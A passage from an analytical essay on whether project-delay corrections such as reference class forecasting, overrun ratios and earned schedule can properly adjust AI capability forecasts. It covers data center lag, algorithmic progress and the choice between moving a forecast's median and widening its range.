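Computing power is 1.7 times lower than planned, and that ratio will be the same in ten years because computing power is still growing at the planned rate of 2.5-fold per year. A milestone that needs a fixed amount of computing power therefore arrives 0.6 years late, whether it was due in two years or in ten.

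The lag stays fixed because companies start new sites before the old ones open. Crusoe began the third and fourth buildings at Abilene in March 2025, about six months before the first was running. If companies had to finish each generation of sites before starting the next, every two-year step would take 2.6 years, and forecasters would be right to multiply the whole forecast by 1.3.

Between those cases, delays may lengthen from one generation to the next, for instance because larger sites need their own power plants and pipelines. The table assumes a new generation every two years. In the middle row, the first generation is 0.6 years late, and the delay grows by 0.3 years with each generation after that.

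| How delays behave | Arrival if planned for year 2 | Planned for year 6 | Planned for year 10 | Yearly growth | Shortfall in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.6 years | 2.6 | 6.6 | 10.6 | 2.5-fold | 1.7 times |
| 0.3 years longer each generation | 2.6 | 7.2 | 11.8 | 2.2-fold | 4.2 times |
| Whole forecast multiplied by 1.3 | 2.6 | 7.8 | 13.0 | 2.0-fold | 8.3 times |

The three assumptions give the same result for the first generation, so a forecaster who looks only at today's late sites can't tell them apart. A fixed lag can also look like a lasting slowdown when it first appears. If sites go from being on time to being 0.6 years late within a year, computing power grows only about 1.4-fold that year, then goes back to growing 2.5-fold a year.

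The evidence on whether delays are lengthening is mixed. Abilene's second phase was less late than its first. But the New Mexico site could be more than two years late, and Sightline expected a larger share of projects to slip in 2026 than in 2025. Most of the sites due in 2028 are bigger than today's, so delays seem likely to lengthen somewhat, though we can't estimate by how much from a few cases.

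A late site doesn't necessarily delay the company that planned to use it. Anthropic arranged to use Colossus 2, a competitor's data center, from June 2026. When OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene, Microsoft took over the neighboring 900-megawatt site.

### Can better software make up for late hardware?

By the estimate used to correct Cotra's forecast, better algorithms have been improving efficiency about threefold per year. With hardware growing 2.5-fold, effective compute then grows 7.5-fold per year. If hardware is 0.6 years late but algorithms improve on schedule, a milestone that needs a fixed amount of effective compute is late by

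0.6 × ln(2.5) / ln(7.5) ≈ 0.27 years

That is a little over three months instead of seven.

The threefold figure is quite uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That range implies a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold improvement per year, which would make the milestone about two and a half to four and a half months late.

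These calculations assume that late hardware doesn't slow algorithm research. But researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and some ideas help only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured gain between 2012 and 2023 came from methods whose advantage grows with computing power. If algorithmic progress were also 0.6 years late, it wouldn't offset any of the hardware delay, and the milestone would be the full seven months late. The actual delay is probably between three and seven months.

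A company short of computing power can also use a larger share of its chips for training. If it uses 30 percent of its chips to train its main model, raising that share to 52 percent makes up for having 1.7 times fewer chips. This leaves fewer chips for customers and other experiments.

### Subtracting a delay twice

The 0.6-year correction applies to forecasts that start from companies' announced plans, but not to those that extend the measured growth in chip sales, because sales figures already exclude chips that late factories haven't made yet. Data center delays also hold sales down if buyers wait until they have somewhere to put the chips. A forecaster who projects 2.5-fold growth from those figures and then subtracts another 0.6 years of growth will get an estimate that is too low by a factor of 1.7.

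Some chips wait after the sale for a building or for power. If they always wait six months, the computing power in use lags sales by six months but grows at the same rate. The projected growth would be too fast only if the wait got longer.

Epoch AI's dates for individual sites also account for some past delays. It usually allows 150 days between a finished roof and a working data center, and it based its date for Abilene's eighth building on how long the third had taken. Its forecasts for the five gigawatt sites were still at least two months too early, so a small correction may be reasonable for sites like those. Adding the full 30 percent would count most of the delay twice.

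## Can a delay correction be applied to an AI forecast?

In reference class forecasting, a planner chooses a class of finished projects, works out the spread of errors in their estimates, decides where the new project belongs in that spread, and corrects its estimate accordingly.

### Correcting the date of a road

Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects*, developed a delay correction for the Hong Kong government. They collected the 25 most recently completed large road projects and left out those begun before 1993, when the government changed how it estimated risk. They then compared planned and actual time to completion, measured from three different project stages.

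| Stage when planners made the estimate | Extra time for an even chance of finishing on time | Extra time for an 80 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Government broadly accepts the project | 26% | 75% |
| Design and investigation | 22% | 53% |
| Ready to invite tenders | 8% | 26% |

Suppose planners say a road will take four more years. If the government has only just accepted the idea, the corrected forecast is about five years for a 50 percent chance of finishing and seven years for an 80 percent chance. If the road is ready for tender, those times fall to 4.3 and five years.

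Flyvbjerg and colleagues also tested their cost corrections by leaving out each of 18 projects in turn and checking whether a correction based on the other 17 would have covered it. The even-chance correction covered nine of the 18, as it should, but almost any 18 numbers would give that result. The nine projects with the smallest overruns each fall below the median of the other 17, so they pass, and the remaining nine fail. The test therefore can't show whether the next road will resemble these 18.

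In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared reference class forecasting with the usual alternatives on data from real projects and found that it gave the best forecasts of both cost and time. Britain's Department for Transport found that with its standard corrections and contingencies, rail projects cost on average only 7 percent more than estimated. But in 2012 an official at the department told Flyvbjerg and colleagues that the amounts it added to estimates had become too high compared with what projects actually cost.

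The method needs good data, and *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* calls getting it the hardest and most time-consuming part. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) concedes that the method also can't predict an outcome more extreme than any in the record. This limit matters little for roads but could matter a great deal for a technology that may speed up its own development.

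### Four corrections to one forecast

In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for Automated Coder was mid-2028, 27 months away. There are at least four ways to correct that forecast using the ratios in the delay records and the AI records.

| Correction | Calculation | Corrected date |
|---|---|---|
| Overrun ratio of 1.7 | 27 × 1.7 = 46 months | Early 2030 |
| Slip rate of 2/3 | 27 ÷ (1 − 2/3) = 81 months | Early 2033 |
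| Pace ratio of 0.75 | 27 ÷ 0.75 = 36 months | Spring 2029 |
| Slip rate of −6, from Kokotajlo's latest revision | 27 ÷ (1 + 6) = 3.9 months | Late July 2026 |

The results are six and a half years apart, and none of them is a sound correction.

The ratio of 1.7 comes from the sixth of a large sample of software projects that had the worst cost overruns. Applying it to an AI forecast assumes that AI development will go as badly as those projects did. It also treats the forecast's median as if it were a planned completion date. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that in August Kokotajlo gave a 90 percent chance of Automated Coder by April 2030. Moving the median to February 2030 would give a 50 percent chance to an outcome Kokotajlo considered almost 90 percent likely. Kokotajlo could be that overconfident, but late software projects are not evidence of it, because their managers were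 setting deadlines, not estimating medians.

The slip rate of 2/3 is the slope of a line through the Webb telescope's planned launch dates. The telescope launched almost five years before the line predicted, and one telescope is a very small reference class. Kokotajlo's forecast date had also just moved earlier, so there was no such slippage to extrapolate.

The pace ratio fails as a delay correction because it measures events against the *AI 2027* scenario, and Kokotajlo's median was already much later than the scenario's date. The AI Futures Project puts Automated Coder at the start of 2027 in the scenario, 21 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 is 39 months after publication, which implied a pace of about 0.54 (21/39). If events are moving at 0.75, that is a reason to move the median earlier, but dividing the remaining 27 months by 0.75 moves it later. The April update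 had also taken the pace into account, noting that progress at 65 percent of the scenario's speed would bring Automated Coder in 2028.

The fourth correction treats one revision as a trend. Kokotajlo's median had moved 18 months earlier in three months, partly because of new data and partly because of a judgment about a single model. July passed without an Automated Coder, and in August Kokotajlo's median was November 2027. The same rule would have implied three months before the April update that AGI never arrives, because the AGI median had been moving later at a slip rate of about 3.

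Kokotajlo's dates kept moving earlier after April, so the revision was in the right direction, at least by his later judgment. But the dates can keep moving at the same speed only if equally surprising news arrives every quarter.

### Where a pace ratio belongs

A pace ratio can properly rescale the scenario on which it was measured. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents a dated scenario, and the AI Futures Project stretches those dates by the measured pace. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the 21 months to Automated Coder become 28, which gives August 2027. At 60 percent, they become 35, which gives early 2028. Kokotajlo gave this calculation little weight and moved the August forecast only one month earlier because of it.

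Like the original, the rescaled date is a most likely date, so it shouldn't replace anyone's median.

Project managers make almost the same calculation, which they call *earned schedule*. Suppose a project should take 20 months, and after ten months the team has finished the work that the plan allotted to the first eight. It has earned eight months in ten, a pace of 0.8. The forecast is then

total duration = time elapsed + (planned duration − time earned) / future pace

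If the team continues at 0.8 of the planned pace, the remaining 12 months of planned work will take 15 months, and the whole project will take 25 months. If the early trouble is over and the rest goes to plan, the project will take 22 months.

By August 2026, about 16 months after publication, real progress had covered about 12 months of the scenario, a pace of 0.75. Nine scenario months remained before the Automated Coder milestone. They would take 12 months at the same pace, which again gives August 2027, or nine months at the scenario's own pace, which gives May 2027.

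A manager may also want to give recent months more weight than early ones. In *Improving project forecast accuracy by integrating earned value management with exponential smoothing*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2017) extended the earned-schedule formulas with exponential smoothing, a standard way to do this. The scenario's first grading put progress at 0.65 of the predicted pace over nine months, or about six months' worth. If the later figure of 0.75 for all sixteen months is comparable, another six months' worth of progress came in the next seven months, a recent pace of almost 0.9. At that pace, Automated Coder would arrive around June 2027. But the AI Futures Project changed what it measured between the gradings, so the acceleration may be smaller or not real.

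Earned schedule works better for construction than for a scenario because a builder has a list of the work and can count, for example, how many of a bridge's 40 piers are standing. Progress through *AI 2027* is an average of things like revenue, test scores and computing power, and nobody knows how much of each it takes to reach Automated Coder. The later months of the scenario also depend on AI speeding up research, so the pace may not stay constant. Even for ordinary projects, another method may be more accurate. In the 2016 comparison, reference class forecasting beat forecasts based on *earned value*, the older method from which earned schedule developed.

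A pace measured too early is mostly noise. In July 2025, three and a half months after the scenario came out, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) reported that the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen 10 of the predicted 20 points, and the best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, had risen 7 of the predicted 27. The post suggested that these milestones might take twice as long as predicted. Stretching the whole scenario by the same factor would put self-improving AI in 2029, though the post called this highly speculative.

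Lifland replied that the scores should move forecasts slightly later but that the post drew too much from a few early data points. Lifland also explained that "mid-2025" had meant the end of August. A commenter pointed out that the post had started from a SWE-bench Verified score of 65 percent, although one model had already scored 70 percent with extra computing power when the scenario came out. By the end of 2025, the best OSWorld score was 72.6 percent, above the 65 percent that the scenario had predicted for the summer, but the SWE-bench Verified prediction was still unmet.

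### What a valid correction needs

The road corrections work because the old and new estimates are of the same kind. In each case, the people responsible for a road said when they would finish it. A company's target for its own AI is fairly similar. OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 could be corrected if there were a record of comparable targets. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, suggest using at least 20 to 30 past projects for such a correction. OpenAI has one so far, the research intern, which it says it delivered on time.

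The estimates also need to come from a *comparable stage*. British guidance adds 66 percent to the estimated cost of a light rail line when planners have only defined the project, 40 percent when they are choosing between options, and 6 percent when they are developing the design. Using the first figure at the last stage would add 11 times the recommended amount. For this reason, Oxford Global Projects' *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplift for transport appraisals* extended the British record to earlier estimates, and to schedules as well as costs. Automated Coder has no agreed stages, so nobody can say which stage's correction to apply to a forecast of it.

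A correction also needs a known direction of error. In Hong Kong, eight in ten road projects finished later than first estimated, so adding time is usually right. AI forecasts have missed in both directions. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast from January 14, 2026, of AI's time horizon at the end of the year, meaning the length of software task it could complete half the time. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than 15. Within about seven weeks, a new model had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. That estimate was very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Still, a rule of always adding time would have made this forecast worse.

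Finally, the correction must not count the same delay twice. Under the British rules, early estimates get a large general addition and no detailed risk analysis. Later estimates include the risks planners have identified, and the general addition shrinks. Hong Kong's planners seem to have counted some risks twice. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues added the planners' contingencies back in, the early cost estimates tended to be too high.

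Lifland's 2025 forecast for a superhuman coder, for example, includes an allowance for unknowns. Lifland moved the date from the model's December 2028 to the middle of 2030, which made the wait, counted from publication, about 1.4 times as long. The adjustment was to the output of one model, which was new and lightly tested, and Lifland hadn't yet made any other allowance for its mistakes.

In August 2026, Lifland wrote that 2030 now looked more right than December 2028. Lifland again set the forecast later than the model's output, but by less than before, because the group had tested the new model much more thoroughly. The British additions similarly shrink as a design matures, but they are based on finished projects, whereas Lifland's adjustment was based on judgment.

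Three months later, Lifland and colleagues expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. If they are right, the superhuman coder will arrive before the end of 2028 and the 2025 allowance made the forecast less accurate. The unknown problems found so far have included errors in both directions. In August the group removed an approximation that would have made Automated Coder look closer than it was. In November it found that its August model had assigned far too low a probability to the speed-up that METR estimated. The allowance was still reasonable when Lifland made it, since models usually leave out steps.

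One delay correction meets all four conditions, but it is small. Forecasters who take data center developers' dates at face value can reasonably add to them the lag of three to seven months from the earlier example.

### Who chooses the class?

The planners of Edinburgh's tram wanted it to count as "standard" civil engineering. In the study behind the official guidance, the relevant part of that class consisted of three road projects. This classification lowered the starting addition to the tram's estimated cost from 66 percent to 44 percent. By 2005 the planners had reduced the addition to 24 percent because they said they were managing the risks well. The final business case in 2007 included 15 percent for risk and no separate allowance for optimism. The tram's costs overran by 52 percent after adjusting for inflation. The guidance available at the time recommended adding 57 percent to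 a rail project's estimated cost if its sponsor would accept a one-in-five chance of overrun.

Flyvbjerg and Budzier draw the strict rule from cases like this that planners should not adjust a forecast for their project's special features unless objective evidence supports the adjustment. Planners nearly always have reasons why their own project is different, and adjusting for those reasons without such evidence makes the forecast too optimistic again. Someone who wants later AI dates can use the same argument against AI forecasters, who say their case is special because AI helps with its own development, much as the tram's planners cited its contracts.

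Critics answer that choosing the class is also a judgment, so the bias enters one step earlier. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, Themsen's case study of a budget made with this method, concludes that attempts to counteract bias outright are futile. One study in the review by Mariani and colleagues found that reference class forecasting became the worst way to set a contingency when the class wasn't specific enough, and "large technology programs" is a very broad class.

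Even a small correction to Kokotajlo's 27-month forecast could move the date later or earlier, depending on the reference class. Transport projects in the Victorian Government's review took 1.12 times as long as planned on average, which would move the date from mid-2028 to about October 2028. On the median test in the survey that forecast AI's 2025 scores, AI made 1.1 times the expected progress, which would move the date to about April 2028. The AI class is closer in subject, but it consists of five related tests over one year, and none of them was a milestone like Automated Coder.

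The strict side is right that forecasters shouldn't be free to drop a class because they dislike the result. But its rule assumes a class that people can agree on and check. Anyone can check whether the next Hong Kong road turns out like the earlier ones, while no AI milestone comparable to Automated Coder has come due yet. To make the choice of class less arbitrary, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021), in *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, interviewed 76 project managers about what makes projects similar. An AI forecaster could likewise write down what counts as similar before looking at any delays, then use every class that qualifies. If the classes disagree, that is a reason for more uncertainty, but not a particular reason to choose a later date.

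### Moving the median or widening the range

*Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) explains that reference class forecasting moves the best guess toward the average of the class and widens the range of outcomes to match the spread of the class. People who want to push AI dates back usually move the best guess without widening the range.

The two changes have quite different effects. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave Automated Coder a 10 percent chance of arriving by January 2027, 50 percent by November 2027 and 90 percent by April 2030. A lognormal curve, which has a long tail of late dates, fits those three points well. The table compares that curve with two alternatives. One makes every wait 1.7 times as long. The other keeps the median but widens the range, so that the 10 and 90 percent points are a quarter of the median wait and four times the median wait, instead of a third and three times.

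| Forecast | Chance by end of April 2027 | Chance by end of 2027 | Chance by April 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's, August 2026 | 25% | 54% | 90% |
| Every wait 1.7 times as long | 10% | 31% | 74% |
| Same median, wider range | 30% | 54% | 84% |

The longer wait and the wider range both make a late arrival more likely, but the longer wait cuts the chance of arrival by April 2027 by more than half, while the wider range raises it slightly. Someone who distrusts a forecast because its model is crude should normally widen the range, since a crude model can be wrong in either direction. They would need evidence about the direction of the error to justify moving the median.

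A forecaster can also widen the range on the late side only. Halstead's version of the August model gave a 70 percent chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60 and 80 percent, which roughly doubled the chance of a wait beyond January 2035. This is a sensible way to account for missing steps, because it makes a very long wait more likely without ruling out a short one.

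Slower progress should usually move a forecast's median later and widen its range. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it might become less confident if AI came to look further away, because the uncertainty would spread over more years. In that case, moving the median later without widening the range would make the forecast overconfident.

November's large shift toward *earlier* dates needs the same scrutiny. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people are changing their forecasts too quickly. Some calculations behind the shift assumed that AI made Anthropic's researchers about seven times as fast. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest models instead of returning to an older one, and the median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or 40 percent of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies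 a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. Anthropic may also have given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of its faster progress. These are good reasons not to treat superintelligence in 2027 as settled, but they don't rule it out.

### A buffer for the builder and a buffer for the neighbor

A builder who promises a date wants to be unlikely to miss it. Suppose each month of lateness costs the builder four times as much as each month of unused buffer. The cheapest promise is then the date by which the builder has an 80 percent chance of finishing, since

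chance of finishing by the promised date = cost of a late month / (cost of a late month + cost of an unused month) = 4/5

For the Hong Kong road that planners expect to take four years, this means promising seven. Flyvbjerg and colleagues warn that managers may use up whatever extra time and money they get, and that money set aside for one road can't pay for another. But a builder who errs on the late side is usually being careful.

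A family whose house stands in the path of the road has the opposite problem. It has to move out before the bulldozers arrive, and if it plans on seven years it will probably be too late. People preparing for a risk from AI are in the family's position. If each month of being unprepared after the AI arrives costs nine times as much as each month of being ready too soon, then

chance that the AI arrives before they are ready = cost of a month too early / (cost of a month too early + cost of a month unprepared) = 1/10

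They should therefore aim to be ready by the date by which the forecast gives a 10 percent chance of arrival. In the August forecasts, that date was January 2027 for Kokotajlo and Halstead and June 2027 for Lifland. These dates were only five months apart, while the medians were up to 26 months apart, so most of the disagreement about medians hardly affects when to be ready. Adding a delay "to be safe" does affect it. If the family in the AI case multiplies Kokotajlo's waits by 1.7, it will aim for the end of April 2027. If Kokotajlo's original forecast was right, its chance of being caught unprepared will then be 25 percent instead of 10 percent.

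The consequences of being wrong determine which part of the distribution to act on, but they are not a reason to forecast an earlier date. A forecaster who moves the dates earlier to encourage preparation makes the forecast less useful to everyone else. People who had already allowed for the danger would also end up counting it twice.

Being ready too soon can also be expensive. A government that spends its whole budget preparing for an emergency in 2027 may have nothing left if the emergency comes in 2031. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting. Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs time beyond 2027, and equally bad if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback for a longer wait. The formula above treats each month as equally costly,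 which suits cheap preparations that can continue for years, such as monitoring AI systems or drafting emergency rules. Steps that are expensive or hard to reverse need a separate calculation, and some may be worth delaying until there is better evidence about the date.
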